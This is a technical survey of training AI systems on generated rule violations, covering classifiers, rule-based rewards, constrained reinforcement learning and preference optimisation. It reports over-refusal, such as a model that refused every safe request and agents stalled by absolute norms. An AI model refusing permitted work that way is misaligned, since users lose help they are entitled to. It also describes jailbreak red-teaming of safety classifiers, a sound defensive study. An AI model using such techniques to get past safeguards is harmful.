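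In a traffic simulator, SYMPLEX learned that a move is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction on a red light. Such rules should transfer to a new map more easily than a list of forbidden positions, and people can read them and object to them. A user can also intervene while the system is forming a rule, for example by supplying a legitimate exception.

Deane and Ray tested an exception by adding a pothole that blocks the road, which the expert avoids by briefly leaving the road. SYMPLEX learned a new rule against driving into the pothole and gave it a larger penalty than the older rule against leaving the road. The agent then left the road to pass the pothole and came back, whereas a learner that treated the older rule as absolute would have been stuck.

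The agent acts correctly, but the logic differs from that of a defeasible norm. No rule says that a car may leave the road to avoid a pothole. Leaving the road is still a violation, but it carries a smaller penalty than driving into the pothole, so a different pair of penalties could produce the wrong choice. A person could fix this by guiding the system towards a rule that states the exception. Deane and Ray's paper briefly describes a case study without quantitative results, so it shows that readable constraints are possible but not how accurate they are or how well the method scales.

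## How can violations be generated from a written rule?

Inferring a norm from behaviour requires an agent that already obeys it, but developers often have a written rule and no record of anyone following it. They can then use the text of the rule to generate behaviour that breaks it.

Suppose a consultant uses a language model to answer email, under the rule "do not disclose a client's private messages unless the client has agreed". To turn the rule into training data, the developer has to split it into cases, generate examples of each, check their labels, add permitted behaviour that looks similar to violations, and balance the set.

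### From one sentence to a set of examples

Disclosure could mean forwarding a message, quoting it, paraphrasing it or hinting at what it contains. The recipient could be a supplier, a colleague or the client's accountant. Together these make twelve cases, but a generator told only to "write some violations" might produce forwarded emails every time. To avoid this, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, divides 46 files of rules into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, then generates examples and tracks coverage one subcategory at a time.

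Splitting the rule also exposes its ambiguities, such as whether the client's accountant counts as an outsider. If the rule doesn't specify this, labellers will decide differently or all make the same unstated assumption. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a long specification for each category of violation, which a language model reads in full before labelling a conversation. The specification for harassment has more than 300 lines, and each rule in it settles a boundary case. The aim is for the document, rather than the labeller's assumptions, to determine the label. A detailed definition can still be wrong, and the labels will then consistently repeat its error.

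A labeller also needs evidence. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models can write fluent workplace rules that nobody can enforce, such as an attendance rule that depends on staff testimony when the system stores only check-in records. The paper's method chooses a rule's scope, trigger, norm, evidence and procedure before wording it. For the email rule, the evidence would include a record of each client's consent. If clients consent by phone and nobody records it, no labeller can tell the exception from a violation.

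The next step is to generate the behaviour. One approach is to write an email and then check whether it breaks the rule. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) reverses this order for Portuguese legal communications. A program draws a specification, with details such as the type of act and the deadline, and fixed rules compute the labels from it before the system produces the text. For the email rule, a program might draw "paraphrase, to a supplier, no consent", compute the label "violation", and have a language model write the email.

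Suppose the client has offered a supplier £35,000 and has told the consultant privately that she could go to £40,000. The supplier asks what the client is willing to pay.

| Example | Consent on file? | Reply to the supplier | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | No | "The client could go to £40,000." | Forbidden |
| Near-miss | No | "The client has offered £35,000." | Permitted |
| Exception | Yes | "The client could go to £40,000." | Permitted |

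The near-miss is a minimal edit of the violation that keeps the same recipient and topic, so a model can't tell the two apart by refusing all discussion of the client's money. The exception repeats the violation word for word, so the model has to use the consent record to distinguish them. Without such exceptions, it could learn an absolute ban.

Each label then needs a check that doesn't rely on the generator. A program can look up the consent record and search the reply for "£40,000", but it will miss a hint such as "a little more might be possible", which a person or a second model would have to catch.

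Finally, the set must have the right proportions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI model that refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers traced this to human-labelled safety comparisons in which a refusal was the better answer three times as often as the worse one. These comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers added refusals as bad answers to safe requests, and the retrained model stopped refusing everything. A generated set can have the same fault, but a developer can fix it by generating more of whatever is missing.

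### Asking a model to break the rule

An early way to replace human labels was to have a language model write two replies to the same prompt and then have a model choose the better one. The two replies are often similar in quality, which makes the choice unreliable. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) instead gave the language model two contrasting prompts, one encouraging it to follow a principle and the other to violate it. The prompt determines the label, so nobody has to judge the replies afterwards.

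For the email rule, the prompts could be identical except for the words "discreet reply" and "indiscreet reply". The RLCD researchers recommend keeping the wording this close so that the replies differ mainly in whether they follow the norm. They trained a preference model on pairs of replies produced this way and used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

They tested the method on conversations that often contained offensive text. They generated examples with either the 7-billion-parameter or the 30-billion-parameter version of the LLaMA language model, and in both cases trained the 7-billion-parameter version. People then compared its replies with those of a model trained on ordinary AI feedback. The two scores in each comparison add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie.

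| Generator | Harmlessness, RLCD vs AI feedback | Helpfulness, RLCD vs AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 5.62 vs 3.38 | 4.64 vs 4.36 |
| 30 billion parameters | 4.71 vs 4.29 | 4.50 vs 4.50 |

Harmlessness improved clearly with the small generator and slightly with the larger one. Helpfulness, the closest measure here of wrongly refused requests, did not fall.

RLCD's preference model did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. It agreed with human harmlessness judgements 52.4% of the time with the small generator and 55.9% with the larger one. The model trained on AI feedback did worse than guessing, at 35.6% and 45.7%. RLCD's advantage therefore came partly from how poor the AI feedback was, and it may not carry over to models that label replies well.

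The method can also label acceptable replies as violations. A generator told to be indiscreet might write a discreet reply, by chance or because it misinterprets the instruction, and that reply would still count as the worse of the two. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection and has the model score both replies after writing them.

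Contrasting prompts also make the two replies very different, which makes the labels more reliable but provides few near-misses. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) generate one reply normally, decide whether the second should be better or worse, and have a model edit the first accordingly. For example, an editor could change the permitted reply about £35,000 just enough to reveal the private limit.

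They also analyse how far generated pairs depart from ordinary ones. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_+$ and $y_-$ the better and worse replies, and $I_+$ and $I_-$ the contrasting instructions. Ignoring label frequencies, training on RLCD's pairs is equivalent to training on ordinary pairs with weights

$$\beta_{\text{RLCD}} = \frac{\Pr(y_+ \mid x, I_+)}{\Pr(y_+ \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(y_- \mid x, I_-)}{\Pr(y_- \mid x)}$$

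A weight of 1 means no distortion. If the instruction to be indiscreet makes a leak 100 times as likely as usual, training gives that leak 100 times its normal weight. RMBoost has only one such ratio, because its first reply comes from the model's ordinary behaviour. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, its weights were closer to 1 than those of earlier methods. Those experiments covered question answering, general instructions and summaries, so they support the editing technique but don't show that it teaches norms.

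### Splitting a rule into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues proposed rule-based rewards, which replace one broad judgement with many narrow ones. A language model acting as grader answers questions such as "does the reply refuse?" or "does it criticize the user?" For the email rule, the questions might be whether a reply contains information found only in a private message, and whether the client has agreed to share it. A reply violates the rule if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

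The researchers started with about 6,700 prompts and used a model trained only to be helpful to generate four replies to each. If the right response was a refusal, they asked it for one good refusal, two flawed ones and one reply with the forbidden content. Automated graders checked each reply for the intended traits, and the system generated a new reply to replace any that lacked them. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to tune the graders' instructions.

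The grader's answers are probabilities $\phi_i$, which the method adds to an ordinary helpfulness reward with weights $w_i$:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

To set the weights, it compares pairs of generated replies and minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one 1.5, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the better reply scores at least 1 point higher. The generated violations calibrate the reward this way, and the grader then scores the policy's output during reinforcement learning.

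Members of the research team then rated replies from three models without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Replies with forbidden content | Safe requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human-labelled safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of the unnecessary refusals, but produced some forbidden content that the model trained on human labels did not. Its improvement over a model with no safety training was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, where the share of unsafe replies fell from 30.7% to 4.0%.

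That last measurement used the same grader questions as the training, so the same grader error could have affected both. If the grader doesn't classify a hint as disclosure, it will reward the hint in training and pass it in the test. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be correlated. As a check, they ran a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the replies to the same prompts, and it classified 4.8% as unsafe. This makes a large shared error less likely, at least for the kinds of content that both systems cover.

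Accuracy also depends on the grader's size. On the 518 human-labelled replies, the largest grader answered 94% of questions correctly on average, and the smallest 44%. Splitting a rule into several questions makes each one easier but creates more chances for error. If a label depends on three questions and the errors are independent, the largest grader gets all three right about 82% of the time.

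### Training a filter on both sides of the boundary

Generated violations can also train a separate filter that blocks forbidden text, leaving the policy unchanged. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such filters at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their "constitution" lists restricted and permitted categories. For chemical weapons, it restricts content about purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals.

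A model trained only to be helpful generates requests in these categories, and both harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be mislabeled as violations. The researchers then translate and paraphrase the examples and add known jailbreak techniques, so that the filter is trained on the same violation in many forms. They also include harmless text from contractors to reduce wrongful blocking.

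The filter on the model's output has to act before the answer is complete, so in training every partial version of an answer gets the label of the whole answer. In the email example, "The client could go to" would be labelled "violation" if the full sentence revealed the £40,000. The filter learns to estimate from the opening words how likely the finished answer is to break the rule, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold.

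The researchers invited 405 people to try to jailbreak the first version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this version refused far too many harmless requests.

A later version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without filters. This version increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. That is a good trade, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on a different version from the one with the low refusal rate.

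*HaloGuard 1.0* covers permitted content in more detail. Each of its 29 files on harmful content also has a set of harmless boundary cases, and 17 more files cover harmless content that several rules might wrongly catch. The amount of permitted material depends on the risk. The rules on violence require examples of figurative language, such as "I could kill for a coffee", while those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons do not.

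Such systems still tend to rely on language models for several steps at once. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to generate, rewrite and score its training texts. These texts illustrate a constitution instead of violating it, but using one model for several steps carries the same risk in both cases. If a model doesn't classify hints as disclosure, it won't generate them as violations or flag them among the permitted examples. Agreement between the generator and the scorer is therefore weak evidence when the same model does both jobs. A consent record or a human reviewer provides a more independent check.

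### Using a theorem prover as the labeller

In a simulated world, a program can often read the relevant facts directly, so it can use logic to label violations in place of the language model. The normative supervisor, the theorem-proving program that overrode forbidden moves in Pac-Man, works this way.

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, defines the violations of action $a$ in state $s$ as

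$$\text{viol}(s,a) = \{\neg l : O(l) \text{ is provable and } l \text{ is not}\}$$

A violation occurs whenever the theorem prover can prove that something is obligatory but cannot prove that it is the case. The agent produces the behaviour during training, so only the label is synthetic.

#### Learning from the prover's labels

The original supervisor blocked moves only after training, so the agent could not plan around the norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) instead used the prover during training, in a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning. The agent receives a penalty of −1 for each forbidden move and learns a second value function, $Q_N$, that estimates the total penalty to expect from each action. Among the actions with the highest $Q_N$, the agent picks the one with the highest value for the task.

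This ranking avoids the difficulty, seen in the courier example, of choosing a penalty. If the designer doubles the penalty, every value of $Q_N$ doubles and the order of the actions stays the same.

Neufeld tested the method in a small version of Pac-Man on a 5-by-3 grid, where eating the ghost earns 200 extra points. The rules require Pac-Man to be benevolent, state that eating a person is not benevolent, and count a blue ghost as a person. From these, the prover derives a prohibition on eating ghosts, which no rule states directly. After 9,000 training games, the agents played 1,000 test games.

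| Training | Supervisor blocks moves during the test? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Norm-guided training removed about five sixths of the violations. Blocking forbidden moves removed every violation, but it ruined the play of an agent that hadn't trained with the norm. Combining the two methods worked best, with only one accidental violation, when Pac-Man collided with the ghost just as he ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

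#### Counting violations

A fixed penalty fails when every available action breaks some norm. In Neufeld's later experiment, a merchant collects wood and ore and carries them to market. A pacifist norm forbids entering dangerous areas, but the merchant must enter one of them. If bandits attack in a dangerous area, a contrary-to-duty norm requires the merchant to negotiate, which means giving up the goods.

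The norm-guided merchant avoided one dangerous area but fought the bandits in the other. Being there already broke a norm, so fighting and negotiating both received −1, and fighting let the merchant keep the goods.

Neufeld's solution is to count violations. Fighting breaks two norms, and negotiating only one. The agent now chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest $Q_N$.
2. Among those, keep the ones that break the fewest norms now.
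3. Among those, take the action with the highest task value.

With this change, the merchant gave up the goods. The count only breaks ties in the current step. $Q_N$ tracks the expected number of future steps with at least one violation, giving later steps less weight, and a step that breaks five norms counts the same as a step that breaks one.

On another map, the merchant could enter a second dangerous area or take a route that later led through two others. It entered the second area, accepting one violation to avoid two. This choice minimizes violations over the whole trip, but the norm forbids entering dangerous areas and doesn't cover trading one entry for another. The method also treats all norms as equally serious, and its logic cannot express deadlines, such as a duty to tell a client about a disclosure within a day.

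#### Doing the logic in advance

Running a theorem prover at every step is slow. Many states differ only in ways that don't affect whether a norm is violated, so Neufeld's normative filter computes the number of violations once for each combination of relevant facts and actions and stores it in a table. During training, the agent looks up the number in this table.

For the merchant, the filter reduced the time for 3,000 training episodes from 4,542 to 21 milliseconds, or by more than 99%. Building the table took another 484 milliseconds, so total time fell by about 89%. For 500 episodes, total time fell by only about a third.

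The table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no fact. Twenty facts give more than a million combinations, and the prover has to check each one with every action. Neufeld keeps the table smaller by leaving out facts that the norms don't mention, and suggests also removing combinations that can never occur.

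## How do negative examples change what the agent does?

The same labelled violations can produce very different behaviour depending on how a developer uses them. The developer can train a classifier on the examples and subtract its score from the reward, train the agent to maximise reward while keeping the score below a limit, or remove the actions the classifier flags from the agent's options. Developers of language models often skip the classifier and train directly on pairs of compliant and violating outputs.

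### Subtracting the classifier's score

Let $\hat c(s,a)$ be the classifier's score, from 0 for permitted to 1 for a clear violation. The agent trains on the reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - p\,\hat c(s,a)$$

A perfect classifier gives the garden route a total score of 1 and the other routes 0. The courier's penalty must then exceed 2, because that is the garden's advantage over the yard.

A real classifier makes mistakes. Suppose its scores add up to 0.8 on the garden route and 0.1 on each of the yard and road routes, perhaps because those also pass some grass. The garden now returns $14 - 0.8p$ and the yard $12 - 0.1p$, so the courier prefers the yard only if $p$ exceeds about 2.9. But if $p$ is above 120, even the yard route returns less than 0, and the courier does better by staying in the depot.

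If a worse classifier scores the yard and road routes at 0.7, no penalty works. The yard beats the garden only when $p$ exceeds 20, but the garden's return falls to 0 at $p = 17.5$. As the designer raises $p$, the courier therefore goes straight from trespassing on every trip to never leaving the depot.

### Penalties for norms that depend on the past

Some norms, such as "reach the market before sunset", depend on more than the current state and action. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) handle such norms with normative restraining bolts, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

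The designer describes what would violate each norm, in a logic with operators such as "eventually" and "until". A program turns each description into an automaton, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and reaches a final state when a violation is complete. The agent receives the automaton's state as part of its own, so it has the part of the past that matters. Whenever automaton $i$ reaches its final state, the agent loses $r_i$:

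$$R' = R - \sum_{i \text{ violated now}} r_i$$

The automaton then resets, so a second violation costs as much as the first.

An earlier version of the restraining bolt rewarded compliance instead of penalizing violations. This backfires with conditional norms, because an agent far from any tree is complying with "do not cut wood" and earns the reward at every step. In one small example, a merchant can waste up to 15 steps in a dangerous area to collect more reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward must exceed 103 per step to stop the merchant from cutting wood but stay below 60 to stop it from waiting, so no single value prevents both. If violations are penalized instead, the merchant gains nothing by waiting.

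Neufeld and colleagues tested the new version in the game where a merchant carries wood and ore to market.

| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, give up the goods | 5 for entering, 120 for not giving up the goods | Gave up its goods in the area it had to cross and avoided the next one |
| Do not cut wood, unless carrying none | 100 for cutting wood, refunded if the exception applies | Cut wood once |
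| Reach the market before sunset | 50 for missing the deadline | Took a shorter, less profitable route |

The first row shows the advantage of a separate penalty for each norm. The norm-guided merchant fought the bandits because two violations carried the same penalty as one. With separate penalties, fighting adds another 120 in penalties. But the researchers chose the penalties by trial and error, and they show the merchant's routes but don't report how often it broke the norms.

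#### Violation rates in Pac-Man

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) measured violation rates in a larger Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. The experiments used two standard algorithms. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table of Q-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

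For each set of norms, they tried 100 penalty settings, with each penalty between 50 and 5,000. With the best setting, they trained 20 new policies per algorithm and tested each policy for 10,000 games.

| Norms | Violations counted | Per game without norms (DQN, PPO) | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat no ghosts | Ghosts eaten | 3.71, 3.64 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Eat no ghosts except blue ones | Orange ghosts eaten | 1.85, 1.82 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
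| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | Missed deadlines | 0.65, 0.73 | 0.121 | 0.056 |
| Eat no ghosts, but eat one before scoring 100 | Missed deadlines | 0.65, 0.73 | 0.406 | 0.036 |

Under the first norm, the DQN agent's average score fell from 1,490 to 869, while its share of games won rose from 84% to 93%. The ghosts it no longer ate explain the lower score, since at 200 points each they account for about 740 points per game.

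In the experiment in the second row, the PPO agent also learned to avoid many ghosts it was allowed to eat. It ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think the input features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. The DQN agent kept using the exception, eating 1.90 blue ghosts per game.

In the last row, the two norms conflict and the deadline has priority. The researchers tuned these penalties with PPO, which won 82% of its games, but DQN won 18% with the same penalties. A good penalty therefore depends on the learning algorithm as well as the norm and the environment.

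Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned each of the first three sets of norms, but training failed on the sets that combined the deadline with the ban on eating ghosts. The researchers blame the delay between the missed opportunity to eat a ghost and the penalty at 100 points. In all the experiments, the game gave the automata correct labels. The researchers warn that noisy labels would cause missed or unjustified penalties.

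They also describe how giving a norm absolute priority can stop an agent from acting. If a self-driving car must avoid collisions above all else, and only the garage is free of risk, its best policy is to stay there. Their search therefore allows slightly more violations of a high-priority norm when this brings a large improvement elsewhere.

### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The second method uses the classifier's score as the cost in a constrained Markov decision process and lets an algorithm set the penalty. The algorithm works with the expression

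$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the penalty. The policy trains to maximize this expression, and after each round the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation.

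For the courier, let $d = 0$ and $\eta = 0.6$, start $\lambda$ at 0, and assume the courier learns the best route in each round. It first crosses the garden at a cost of 1, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.6 per round. After four rounds $\lambda$ is 2.4, the garden is worth 11.6, and the courier switches to the yard. If someone then locks the yard gate, the garden is worth more than the road, so the courier trespasses again. Three rounds later $\lambda$ reaches 4.2 and the courier takes the road. With a fixed penalty of 3, it would have kept crossing the garden permanently. But this correction requires training to continue, and $\lambda$ rises only after the courier trespasses.

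The multiplier can also overshoot. With $d = 0.1$, each round of trespassing adds 0.54 to $\lambda$ and each round of compliance subtracts 0.06. The courier settles into a cycle of one round in the garden and nine in the yard. Its average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.1, but if training stops in the garden round, the final policy trespasses on every trip.

Larger problems have similar swings. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. As a remedy, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adjust the multiplier using the current error and its rate of change as well as the accumulated error. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This method reduced the swings in simulation,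 but its developers have not yet applied it to real robots.

Another remedy adds a squared penalty with strength $\rho$. *CSPO* explains that this penalty starts to act before the policy reaches the limit, once $J_c(\pi) - d$ exceeds $-\lambda/\rho$. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\rho = 10$, that happens when the cost is within 0.2 of the limit. However, $\rho$ also controls how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ grows, so a poor choice can bring the swings back.

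A single multiplier also applies the same weight to violations in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state. According to the paper, such a network can wrongly penalize safe places near a hazard, such as the pavement beside the garden. The method uses the squared penalty to stabilize training.

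Constrained policy optimization instead limits each change to the policy. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the method predicts the cost of each update and shrinks or corrects updates that would exceed the cost limit. In theory, this keeps any overshoot small.

### Learning a constraint from good and bad demonstrations

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning both the reward and the constraints from text. Their framework takes positive demonstrations $\tau^+$, such as a correct and polite answer, and negative ones $\tau^-$, such as an answer that insults the user. If $R(\tau)$ is the discounted reward of a demonstration and $C_k(\tau)$ its discounted cost under constraint $k$, the objective is to maximize

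$$\sum_{\tau^+} \log P(\tau^+) \;-\; \sum_{\tau^-} \log P(\tau^-) \;-\; \kappa \sum_k \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C_k] - H_k\big)^2$$

where

$$P(\tau^+) \propto e^{R(\tau^+)}, \qquad P(\tau^-) \propto e^{R(\tau^-) - \sum_k \alpha_k C_k(\tau^-)}$$

The first term makes good demonstrations more probable and the second makes bad ones less probable, partly by giving them a higher cost. The weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each cost counts. The last term, with strength $\kappa$, keeps each expected cost near its limit $H_k$. Because this term squares the difference, it also penalizes a policy for being safer than required. If the limit is 0.1, an expected cost of 0 gets the same penalty as 0.2.

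The policy then trains with a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. The full framework also samples varied conditions and reduces the cost of the worst outcomes.

Chua and colleagues tested only a small part of this. Their agent crossed a 5-by-5 grid, reading states such as "You are in room (2, 3)", and had to avoid one dangerous cell, then two. The researchers supplied the reward and fixed the penalty at 0.5. The agent learned the cost as a table with one number for each pair of state and action, so the experiment did not produce a constraint in natural language. During training, the researchers labelled every step of a negative demonstration as a violation, including the harmless steps before the dangerous cell.

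| Agent | Success, one dangerous cell | Violations per trip, one dangerous cell | Violations per trip, two dangerous cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16% | 1.76 | 2.59 |
| Hand-written constraint | 21% | 1.10 | 1.86 |
| Learned constraint | 21% | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 90% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The learned table reduced violations, but results varied widely over the ten trials and most trips still failed. DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations with the learned constraint, which the paper's abstract presents as a main result. But it reached the goal safely only 20% of the time, versus 90% with a hand-written constraint. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, as it would be if two of the ten agents always succeeded and the other eight never did. An agent that rarely reaches its goal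 can easily avoid two cells, so the lack of violations is weak evidence that it learned the constraint well.

### Removing forbidden options

A developer can avoid choosing a penalty altogether by deleting any action whose score exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a:\;\hat c(s,a) \le t} Q(s,a)$$

If the classifier flags the step into the garden, the courier never takes it, whatever the reward. But classifier errors also take full effect. The agent can't take an action that scores just over the threshold, however valuable it is, and gets no penalty for one that scores just under. If the classifier flags every action, the agent has no action left to take, which is a problem for the merchant who has to cross a dangerous area.

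A robot can move in infinitely many ways, so it can't check a list of actions. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, train a network to output limits on movement for each state, in the form $Gx \le h$. When the policy proposes a movement $\tilde x$, the system carries out the closest permitted one:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \|x - \tilde x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gx \le h$$

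For example, if the courier is 0.3 metres south of the garden and proposes to move 1 metre north and 0.5 metres east, the system shortens the northward part to 0.3 metres and leaves the eastward part unchanged.

The network learns the limits from positive and negative examples. A positive example must satisfy every limit, so its loss is the largest amount by which it breaks any limit. A negative example must break at least one limit, so its loss is the smallest margin by which it satisfies any limit. If a forbidden movement is within one limit by 0.2 and another by 0.5, its loss is 0.2. Training therefore tightens the limit that is closest to excluding the movement.

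Pham and colleagues define a negative example as an action that makes failure inevitable, even if the failure comes later. For example, a car that accelerates after passing its minimum braking distance has made the mistake before it hits anything. The system generates its own examples by running several learners in parallel, including one that tries to recover from doubtful situations. In simulated tasks that required avoiding collisions, agents whose actions were limited using these examples earned more reward in fewer rounds of training.

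### Contrasting compliant and violating outputs

Language models can learn from negative examples without a separate classifier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a prompt $x$ with a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$. It compares the policy $\pi$ with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training, and minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

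The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the outputs' relative probability. The loss falls when the preferred output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this ratio, it can fall even when both outputs become less probable.

In the email example, training might change the probabilities of the permitted and violating replies like this:

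| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "The client has offered £35,000." | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "The client could go to £40,000." | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All other replies | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The ratio improves from 2 to 10, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the compliant reply is now half as likely as before. The other replies have gained a total probability of 0.19, and the loss doesn't determine which ones gain it. They could include "I'll check with the client", which is harmless, or "a little more might be possible", which hints at the secret.

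A courier agent penalized for its route switches to the one with the next-highest return, because the reward ranks every route. Direct preference optimization (DPO) ranks only the two outputs in each training pair, so any effect on other outputs comes from how the model represents them.

### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred output's probability "likelihood displacement". In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train a model on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

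They trace this to the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If $W_z$ is the vector for token $z$, any token outside the pair gains probability according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z \mid x) \;\propto\; W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. As a simplified illustration, let the vectors be single numbers that measure agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. Training "No" over "Never" pushes in the direction $-2 - (-3) = 1$, which is towards agreement. "Yes" lies in that direction, so it gains.

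Razin and colleagues then tested the effect on refusals. For each unsafe prompt, a model wrote two replies, and a second model labelled them as refusals or not. A refusal counted as better than an answer, and a reward model broke ties. DPO training on these pairs made both of the models they trained refuse less often on the training prompts.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
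| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. For over 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so many of the rejected outputs didn't violate the norm. Training on these pairs made one refusal less likely in favour of another that was as similar to it as "Never" is to "No". Training separately on pairs of two harmful replies also reduced refusals.

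*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives conditions under which the lost probability goes mainly to the next most likely output. In the email case, that would be dangerous if the model's next most likely reply were a hint. Razin and colleagues give the model's representations a larger role in their analysis, and consider it hard to say in general which kinds of replies will become more likely.

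### Preventing the displacement

The most effective remedy in Razin and colleagues' experiments was to choose better pairs. They score the similarity of two replies using hidden embeddings, the vectors that represent the text at each position. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected replies, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusals rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Human-labelled pairs of clearly different replies caused no displacement.

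Near-misses teach a classifier where the boundary lies, but in contrastive training, a pair of replies that differ by one phrase can cause displacement, in which the compliant reply becomes less likely along with the violating one. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) cites such small differences as a known cause. However, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between two replies predicted displacement poorly, so developers should check how similar the model's representations of the two replies are before discarding near-misses.

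*Post-training for Efficient Communication* deals with the problem by replacing DPO with a loss called APO-zero:

$$L = -\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\right) + \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

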